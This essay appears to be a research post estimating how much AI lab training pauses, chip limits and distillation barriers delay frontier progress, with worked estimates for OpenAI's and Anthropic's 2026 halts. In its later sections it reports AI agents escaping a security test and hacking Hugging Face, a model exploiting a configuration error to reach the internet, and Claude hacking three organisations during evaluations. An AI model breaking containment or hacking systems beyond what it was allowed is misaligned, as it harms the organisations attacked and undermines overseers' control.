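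The project also proposes reserving 70% of companies' computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, though the project assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities by as much as that 5% does. In its modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than this split while models are weaker and slower progress once they are stronger. The rule also has little effect if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

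The project considers a pause by the whole United States, so the relevant lead is the one over China, which is much longer than a single lab's. It estimates the raw lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. In the home-made model, China moves at 1 − *d* of its normal speed during the halt and catches up after *L* ÷ (1 − *d*). For that to take a year, *d* has to be between one third, for an eight-month lead, and two thirds, for a four-month lead. These values are no more certain than the one-year estimate, which is the project's judgement.

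The project expects an international agreement to provide much more time, possibly decades, but warns that unused computing power could build up and cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. In the formula, such a collapse would be a long pause with a high *r*. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* gives a reason to expect a smaller buildup, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and a worldwide halt would probably slow chip improvement too.

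## Judging what competitors do when the leader stops

The formula for the delay uses the time the runner-up loses for each week the leader pauses (*d*) and the time it gains from the leader's absence (*e*). Nobody can measure either in advance. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese labs, which have followed American ones for years.

### Four possible responses

A competitor can carry on as before, speed up, slow down or pause too.

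| Response | Values in the formula | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | *d* and *e* near 0 | Releases keep to the old schedule and the old rate of improvement |
| Speeds up | *e* above 0 | The lab takes over chips, staff or customers, and its next models beat its own trend |
| Slows down | *d* between 0 and 1 | Releases slip, or improve little once they match the leader's last model |
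| Pauses too | *d* near 1 | The lab names what it has halted and for how long, and lets somebody check |

Other American labs are more likely to speed up than Chinese ones. Someone else would soon use any chips that a pausing lab gave up, since Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Researchers who left would probably stay in the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. Chinese labs also pay roughly an eighth as much.

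Model releases are a late sign of how rivals respond to a pause. A training run can easily take three months, so a model that a rival releases a few weeks into the pause was probably in training before it began. Pretraining progress might show a response sooner if labs published it. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has released figures on how well its base models predict text and has suggested using this measure to help pace the frontier.

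A rival may also slow down for reasons unrelated to the pause. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese labs that lose access to American models' outputs have trouble first with post-training, the stage after pretraining, so their smaller updates suffer. He says labs that lose chips have trouble with the large pretraining runs behind their flagship models. If updates got worse after an American pause while flagship models stayed on schedule, the likely cause would be the lack of a leader to learn from.

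### Whether someone else would do it anyway

People who think a pause by one lab is pointless often argue that someone else will build the same thing anyway. The small gaps between labs support this argument. Another lab has usually matched a leading model within two to three months, and Epoch AI finds that even Chinese models trail by only seven months on average.

Reasoning models show how fast rivals can follow. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Uncomfortably close*, DeepSeek previewed a model with the same ability, and Alibaba released one a week later, less than three months after o1.

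But the same example supports the other side, because the rivals moved after OpenAI had shown that the method worked. One forum commenter argues that many researchers were already tinkering with the idea, but that it took o1 to get companies to put vast resources into it. Another argues that many academics doubted that making language models larger would keep improving them, and that if OpenAI hadn't tried, another lab might have taken years or even decades to commit enough money.

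A case from China fits this view. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis, and its chief executive decided to bet on language models because of ChatGPT. This is one person's account of what would have happened, though that person is familiar with the company.

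Both sides can be right about different kinds of progress. Once a method has worked and investors have paid for the chips, a rival will probably take the next step whether or not the leader does. A rival is much less certain to find the next method. A six-week pause mostly affects steps that the labs have already planned, so "someone else will do it" is a reasonable assumption for a short pause. That assumption becomes weaker as the pause gets longer.

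Forum users have estimated how much individual labs speed up AI, though these estimates are opinions rather than measurements. In 2023, one user guessed that Anthropic's existence had sped up AI by 3 to 5 months over about nine months. They reasoned that OpenAI had no other rival with products as capable, so without Anthropic it could have waited longer to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to add features to them. Someone replied that releasing a product months earlier doesn't make more advanced AI arrive that many months earlier, since research would have continued during the wait. That seems right. The guess is mainly about release dates, and the effect on the frontier was probably smaller.

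A later commenter thought it plausible that powerful AI would be delayed by 5 to 10 years if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. The commenter believed the other labs were following those three, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying.

The growth rates from earlier sections give a way to check this. Suppose the remaining labs start six months behind, about where Meta was in August 2026. If their methods stop improving without the leaders, growth in computing power still carries them forward at 56% of the normal speed. If their methods improve at half the usual rate, they move at 78%. They then reach a target that was *x* months away after

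(6 + *x*) ÷ speed

months, and the delay is that time minus *x*.

| Other labs' methods | Delay to a target one year away | Delay to a target four years away |
|---|---|---|
| Improve as fast as before | 6 months | 6 months |
| Improve half as fast | 11 months | 21 months |
| Stop improving | 20 months | 49 months |

Even the last row falls short of five years. If methods normally improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the bottom right figure rises to eight years, so the commenter's range is possible. But that scenario requires the remaining labs to invent almost nothing, and AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with leading the world in research on efficient models. The range would also be possible if investors lost interest and stopped buying chips, which they might do if the three most successful labs had just shut down their research.

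### What it is worth to follow a leader

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined what Chinese labs would do if American ones slowed down. It describes the Chinese labs as currently "drafting", a cycling term for riding behind someone who blocks the wind. Distillation is the best-known way to draft. Chinese labs can also wait for the leaders to show which methods work, or buy training data and reinforcement learning environments months later at perhaps a tenth of the price. They also get ideas from published research and gossip, and occasionally from theft.

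Its main figure for the value of drafting comes from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should put American labs 13 months ahead, but that distillation lets competitors make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to the measured one.

80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The institute's conversion uses a logarithmic scale, on which a fourfold increase closes half of a sixteenfold gap, because four is the square root of 16.

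Chinese labs use American models heavily. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The article explains that these messages are valuable because American labs now spend over half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and distillation lets others learn the results without repeating the work. In one study, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a larger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

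None of this directly shows how many months distillation saves. The institute had to calibrate its estimate on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It agrees that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but describes most of it as routine processing of existing data. It also describes the campaigns Anthropic reported as having very mixed effects. Moonshot also says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. ChinaTalk, however, suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, because the institute counted only distillation.

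Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate agrees with the institute's figure, but Khan has written for the institute, so it isn't independent support.

The 13-month estimate is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold advantage to give a lead of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. The Institute for Progress's conversion falls between the two. At twelvefold growth a year, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of 11 months and a fivefold advantage a lead of 8 months.

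ChinaTalk doubts the argument that Chinese labs close the gap by finding ways to get more out of each chip, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Epoch AI also argues that copying doesn't make up for a large shortage of chips. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to find out which details matter and then spend months training a model with it. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

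Drafting may account for half of the lead, but that half is a head start of 6.5 months, so it doesn't imply that Chinese labs would move at half speed without a leader. If all American labs stopped, Chinese labs could still learn from the models already on sale, and would match them after about seven months. The frontier would be delayed by seven months if they then continued at their usual speed, or by 13 if they had to wait for the number of chips that each further step normally takes. The AI Futures Project's judgement that China would need about a year falls within this range. The delay would be longer if Chinese methods also improved more slowly, as in the table above.

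### Limits on compute and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might act. In one, the government limits what labs can use, such as computing power or AI models that do AI research. In the other, labs keep building but hold each new model back longer to test it.

It predicts that limits on computing power will shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. The table calculates the loss for different cuts, assuming that drafting always recovers half of the lead.

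| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (today) | 13 months | 7 months |
| 8-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4-fold | 7 months | 3 months |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Giving up half of the chips would therefore shorten American labs' actual lead by less than two months. A freeze is more dangerous than a single cut because its effect grows every year. If American computing power stayed constant while China's grew fourfold a year, the American advantage would fall to fourfold after one year and disappear after two.

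A limit on using AI for AI research could also delay a lab by more than the table shows. If AI help doubles the speed of research, a year without it sets a lab back six months. That would erase almost all of the measured lead if Chinese labs kept using such help and weren't slowed by having less to copy. Their weaker models and smaller supply of chips for this work would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

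Delaying releases can increase American labs' lead. ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese labs gain about six months by learning from released American models, and that American labs hold their models for six months longer. Chinese labs then learn from those models six months later, so their own models also arrive about six months later. The gap between released American and Chinese models hardly changes, but the gap between the best American models, including unreleased ones, and the best Chinese models grows from about 7 months to 13.

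Holding models back for longer than about six months wouldn't slow Chinese labs further, since they could stay 13 months behind without any help. If American labs held models for an extra year, their newest public models would be only about a month ahead of the Chinese ones. The American labs would still have much better models internally, but customers would see almost no difference. ChinaTalk expects the American labs to lose revenue in that case, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

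Within that limit, delayed releases give the labs time for testing without giving up much of the lead.

### When followers can no longer copy

OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the company's models keep hidden. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says its measures have cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue.

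If these barriers hold, Chinese labs would gain less from following American ones, so an American pause would slow them less. But by the institute's figures, a Chinese lab that can't distil would also be 13 months behind when the pause began, instead of 7. American labs could then pause for longer before losing the lead, and a permanent halt would delay the frontier by 13 months instead of between 7 and 13.

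The barriers may not work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude and sometimes sells users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a developer's computer has to receive the model's commands to carry them out, and a follower can check copied code by running tests.

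RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

Early signs suggest that the barriers are slowing some labs anyway. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

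This resembles what would happen to followers if American labs stopped releasing models, so it is some of the best evidence that *d* is above zero. But it is hard to separate from the effect of a new American rule, which on 19 November restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The same source expects the rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, expects that losing all of it would stretch the time between major releases from six months to a year or more.

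The effect on China as a whole should be smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips make up nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If China lost both and replaced neither, the American advantage in computing power would grow from 16-fold to about 29-fold, and the lead due to this advantage alone from 13 months to 16. Large Chinese companies also have stockpiles of chips, which small labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai mostly lack.

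In the long run, the barriers could make Chinese labs more independent. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his lab from distilling other companies' models, partly because he reportedly thinks a lab can catch up by distilling but will find it hard to get ahead that way. If other Chinese labs agreed and put more effort into their own research, an American pause in 2028 would slow them less than one today.

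The lead needed for a pause is partly a political question. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead was enough, nobody gave a clear answer. She argues that people keep demanding a larger lead because they fear China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data, although none of these would matter much during a pause. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use that power for AI without enough advanced chips. If no lead is ever considered large enough, people can always argue for getting further ahead before slowing down.

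### Whether a pause would spread

The usual argument for pausing alone is that other labs would join. In a forum post from June 2026, the author imagines that Anthropic stops capabilities work for three months, lets outsiders verify this, and asks other labs to do the same. The author expects this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute, which the author had thought unlikely. Others add that people take a company's warning more seriously when the company also gives something up.

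Sceptics reply that a lab can pause like this only once and that other labs probably wouldn't follow. The pausing lab would use up a lead that might be worth more later, when the models are more dangerous. Less careful labs would then build the most advanced systems. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a petition for an international way to slow development. The signatories write that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

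Whether spreading matters depends on the length of the pause. The earlier example of a six-week pause by a lab with a two-month lead delays the frontier by four weeks whether or not the others join. A one-year pause by the same lab, with no catch-up or effect on rivals, delays it by two months if the lab acts alone and by 12 if everyone joins. Even a 10% chance that they all join raises the expected delay from two months to three:

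0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3

But in the other 90% of cases, the lab ends the year ten months behind the new leader.

How bad it would be for another lab to take the lead depends on which lab it is and how hard the safety problem is. One commenter argues that if a capable AI can solve the problem, any leader will use it to do so, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If the problem is too hard for anyone, it doesn't matter who leads. This argument leaves out cases in which a careful lab would succeed and a careless one wouldn't, which are the cases that concern people who worry about handing over the lead.

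There is little direct evidence on whether one lab's pause would spread to its competitors. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. The letter was a request from outsiders, so it doesn't show how rivals would respond to a leader that had already stopped.

If two labs pause after the same event, both may be reacting to the event, rather than one pausing because the other did. Axios attributes the growing support for a slowdown to a series of events in 2026, including the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment. Without such an event, one lab's pause might not lead others to pause at all. The evidence that one pause led to another would be stronger if the second lab had no incident of its own, referred to the first lab's pause and set matching conditions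 for resuming.

A government could avoid the problem by applying the same rule to every lab. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest defining in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky, then giving companies incentives to move resources to safer work once they reach that point. One of their criteria is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and for now they recommend only preparations.

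### What labs may lawfully agree

Labs that doubt their competitors would follow a pause could agree on one beforehand, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They usually put agreements to limit output in this group, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

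Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In an earlier case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

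The risk depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would tie pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers are told and also pause work on similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, and Felstead's analysis implies a different legal risk for each.

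| Version | Why other labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual agreement | The labs have promised each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pause | In between |
| Legal duty | A law requires it | Mostly removed |

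Alaga and Schuett hoped that using a third party would avoid some of the antitrust problem. Felstead finds that version easier to defend, but notes that one company's failed test would still limit another company's output. He also points out that the features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. The legally safest version therefore gives a lab the least assurance that its rivals will stop.

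Competitors can cooperate on matters narrower than a pause. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, which doesn't require any of them to stop developing or selling models. For a pause, Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidance on when they would apply the rule of reason. A law requiring pauses would be the cleanest solution, though he considers it the least likely in the near term.

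A coordinated scheme would make the delay easier to predict, because it would settle in advance who stops, what they stop and when they may resume. It would also make it harder for followers to catch up by using other labs' work, since labs would stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already on sale. The proposal leaves some of the hardest details open, such as how dangerous a model has to be and which other models count as similar. A narrow definition of "similar" would let rivals continue most of their work.

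The scheme also doesn't bind labs that haven't joined, so if only the American labs took part, China's lag behind the frontier would still limit the delay.

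## Estimating the delay from the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training twice in 2026. The frontier's delay from a halt is the smaller of the lab's own delay and its lead, so the first step is to estimate the lab's own delay:

lab's delay = length of the halt × share of progress that stopped × (1 − catch-up share)

The middle factor accounts for the fact that none of the four halts stopped everything. Three of them mainly affected reinforcement learning, which uses over half of American labs' computing power. The low estimates below assume that a complete stop to reinforcement learning stopped half of a lab's progress, and that the lab later regained a third of the lost time. The high estimates assume that it regained none.

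The lead is harder to estimate. OpenAI's measured lead of about two months in September may have been zero, in which case its halt would have delayed the frontier only if other labs slowed down too.

### OpenAI in August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

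OpenAI said it paused because of the hack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It wanted time to secure its research systems and monitor more of its models' activity.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. On 18 August many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Even so, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI links the rise to its coding agents and to more computing power. Many small experiments can't replace one very large run, but the record makes it unlikely that research nearly stopped.

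Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as part of a price-cutting strategy, so it didn't threaten OpenAI's position at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. The largest run had restarted only six days earlier, too late to have produced Astra, so the hold probably affected a later model.

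For the low estimate, suppose that the largest run wouldn't have been ready before 28 August anyway. Only the two-week halt then counts, and the lab's delay is

14 days × 1/2 × 2/3 = 5 days

The high estimate of the delay is 38 days, assuming that the run was ready on 21 July, when OpenAI announced the hack, and that all progress depended on that run. This estimate is less plausible, because it is correct only if the smaller runs and the record number of experiments contributed nothing.

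The new monitoring, with its 20% overhead, may have cost OpenAI more time than the two-week halt did. If the inference it covers is half of the computing power OpenAI uses for research, the same research now takes 10% more. With effective computing power growing twelvefold a year, the lab reaches any given point

log 1.1 ÷ log 12 = 0.038 years

later, or 14 days. This is a rough figure, and it would still apply if OpenAI had introduced the monitoring without pausing anything.

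### Anthropic in the summer

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a similar discovery at Anthropic, which the company disclosed on 30 July. Its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks to improve alignment and security. It also halted hacking evaluations run by outside companies.

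Training in lower-risk environments could continue. The exact length of the pause and the share of training it covered are not public, so estimating the delay requires assuming both. Fortune (2026) describes the two companies as competing to look careful about safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. That competition gave Anthropic a reason to keep the pause narrow.

A low estimate might assume that the pause lasted three weeks and that the paused environments made up a fifth of reinforcement learning, or a tenth of all progress. If Anthropic later regained a third of the lost time, the delay was between one and two days. A high estimate might assume that the pause lasted six weeks and stopped all reinforcement learning, and with it half of the lab's progress. If Anthropic regained none of the lost time, the delay was three weeks.

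Gemini 3.7 Flash probably came out during this pause too. OpenAI's Astra came out days after Anthropic's post, but OpenAI had been evaluating it since at least early August.

The overlap between the two companies' halts matters more than either release. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were level and each lost nine days. The formula gives no delay to the frontier for either halt alone, because neither lab led the other. But if both labs are nine days late, so is the frontier, unless a third lab was close enough to pass them. For overlapping halts, the formula should therefore use the lead over the next lab still working at full speed.

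### OpenAI in September

In late September, after another escape, OpenAI announced a wider halt, pausing training of its most advanced models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot.

In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after this pause began. The pause therefore started on 20 September. OpenAI described the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Counting from the public announcement would make the pause too short, and counting to the October post would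 make it about a month.

OpenAI didn't list pretraining among the work it resumed, so pretraining may have continued during the pause. The company also used a lot of computing power to run agents that tried to break out of its research systems, so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. That work did little to make the next model more capable.

Agents' share of research labour provides a separate check on the delay from the halt to internal inference. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours of human work. If an agent's workday counts the same as a person's, stopping every agent would cut research labour to 1 ÷ 4.1, or 24% of its usual level. With the exponents of 0.1 to 0.44 inferred from interviews with lab researchers, research would then slow by 13% to 46%. Over 11 days, that would be a delay of 1.5 to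 5 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI could still use older models.

For the whole halt, the low estimate is

11 days × 1/2 × 2/3 = 4 days

and the high estimate is the full 11 days. OpenAI's measured lead was longer than that, so if the lead was real, the frontier slipped by the same amount.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the halt. It must have finished training that model before the halt began.

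OpenAI kept one restriction after the halt. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and plans to continue until its safeguards improve. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them, and it says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. The restriction should therefore slow OpenAI only slightly, but even a 1% slowdown would set it back almost four days over a year, as much as the low estimate for the halt.

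### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned the release for October.

This decision delayed customers but not the frontier, because the model already existed. The wait ended with the next version. Zvi Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November. Counting from 1 October, customers waited at most eight weeks for an Astra model newer than GPT-6.

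The low estimate of the delay in public access is zero, since customers could already use Opus 5.5, and Google announced its Carbon model in October. If either was as good as GPT-6.1 Astra, the public lost nothing in general ability. OpenAI never released Astra, so outsiders can't compare the models properly.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Dario Amodei announced the fourth halt on 30 November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to have time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. The delay will grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied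 with its progress by January.

Most other work continued, including smaller-scale research. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. It has since paused the general release of newer advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which quotes Amodei describing "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches. Only the delays to internal use can slow progress at the frontier.

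#### Whether six weeks is "very substantial"

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is fair for Anthropic's position among American labs, since rivals have usually matched a leading model within two to three months and six weeks is about half to two-thirds of that lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs trail by six to seven months, and six weeks is about a fifth of that gap.

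Six weeks also covers more progress than it used to, if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval for that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Over most of that period, the frontier rose by about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.7 points every six weeks. At twice the speed, it would rise by 3.5 points in six weeks.

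Tech Trenches is less impressed and points out that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months with much less publicity, but the two delays aren't directly comparable because Mythos was already finished. The blog also argues that investors saw no cost in the six weeks, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. They closed 15.9% up, according to WPXI. But an index provider added the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the price is weak evidence either way.

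#### How much Anthropic loses

The earlier estimate that a lab makes up a third of the time lost in a six-week pause fits Amodei's admission that smaller-scale research will recover only part of the lost time. On that estimate, a six-week pause causes a four-week delay.

The other measures in the essay add to this delay. On the earlier assumptions, each 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help build its successors adds about 2.8 days. If Anthropic trains four such models a year, which is a guess, the rule adds about 11 days of delay a year. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit.

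The staff moves to safety work could cause a longer delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the dozens of employees who moved first came mainly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, which normally make models more capable, and that the more than 100 now following include some senior technical leaders. If their absence slows capability work by 5%, a target one year away arrives 2.7 weeks late.

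That loss may be smaller in practice. Some of the safety work consists of improving training environments and pretraining data, which could also make the model more capable. Claude is also doing part of the security work, such as helping to write replacements for outside software.

With no catch-up, the high estimate for a target one year away is

6 weeks + 1.6 weeks + 2.7 weeks = about 10 weeks

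where the last two terms are the 14-day rule and the staff moves. Any extension of the postponement would add to this. "November to January" could cover as many as 13 weeks, from the first day of November to the last day of January.

#### Whether the halt fell at a natural break

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the essay asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining its newest models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Labs don't start a new frontier model every month, and after a pretraining run they often need the chips for reinforcement learning. If that happened here, the halt caused no delay.

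There is good evidence that Anthropic did change its plans. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, found the delay in the S-1, the document Anthropic filed with regulators before selling shares. The filing is dated 26 October, more than a month before the essay, and lists a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new base model among the risks to investors. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences. Another commenter argues that an employee would be tempted to expose such a public claim if it were untrue, and a third doubts that Anthropic would risk its reputation for such a small gain.

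None of this answers the commenter's question. Anthropic can truthfully say that it moved a start date even if the chips, the data or the code wouldn't have been ready in November. Projects of this size often start late, and an outsider can't tell whether November was a firm date or a hopeful one.

The low estimate therefore has to be zero, but four weeks seems more likely, because a company that only wanted to appear to pause could have avoided the expense of moving so many people off capability teams.

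The frontier's delay also depends on how far ahead Anthropic was, if at all. METR's report shows that the company's internal models are more advanced than its public ones, but the same may be true of its rivals. If Anthropic is equally likely to have no lead, a one-month lead or a two-month lead, a four-week setback delays the frontier by an average of 2.7 weeks, because the delay is zero with no lead and four weeks with either of the others. In the high case, a two-month lead limits the frontier's delay to a little under nine weeks.

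#### Why Gemini 4 Neon wasn't a response

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, about three weeks after Anthropic's filing mentioned the delay. Three weeks is too short to train such a model, so Google almost certainly began training Neon before anyone there could have read the filing, rather than in response to it. Most people heard of Anthropic's delay only on 30 November, when Neon was already on sale.

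The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 6.2 models, which also came out before the essay. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded with their own essay on the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz doesn't report a matching halt at OpenAI.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about six weeks this autumn. That estimate is too high for training, since the September halt lasted 11 days. The total delay could be six weeks or more only for customers, if the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is included.

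### What would confirm or refute the estimates

The gap between the low and high estimates comes mostly from facts that the labs know and outsiders don't.

| Halt | Delay | The low estimate is right if | The high estimate is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 5 to 38 days | The largest run wasn't ready until late August | It was ready in July, and the next flagship depended on it |
| Anthropic, summer | 1 to 21 days | The paused environments used little of the training compute | All reinforcement learning stopped for six weeks |
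| OpenAI, September | 4 to 11 days | Pretraining and other research continued | Nearly all capability work stopped |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, public access | 0 to 8 weeks | Models already on sale were as good | Nothing on sale matched it until OpenAI's 6.2 models |
| Anthropic, pretraining | 0 to 10 weeks | The chips were due for post-training anyway | The chips, data and code were ready in November |

Release dates will help most with the last case. If pretraining starts in January and takes 90 days, it will end in April at the earliest, and post-training will follow. If Anthropic releases its next base model before then, either the company started earlier than it said or the postponed model wasn't the next one. A rival's response to the November essay couldn't appear in a newly trained model before about March 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and the 6.2 models in November.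 That short gap is evidence against the longest estimates for August, but it doesn't rule them out, because the 6.2 models might have come even earlier without the hold.

Index scores are too imprecise to detect most of these delays. At the frontier's usual rate of improvement, a four-week delay lowers a lab's score by 1.1 points, while the error on each recent top model is about 3 points either way. Even at twice that rate, the expected shortfall of 2.2 points is within the error. The top score in late November was above the trend, so the frontier didn't visibly stall, but the score might have been higher without the halts. A shortfall would be detectable only if a delay lasted several months.

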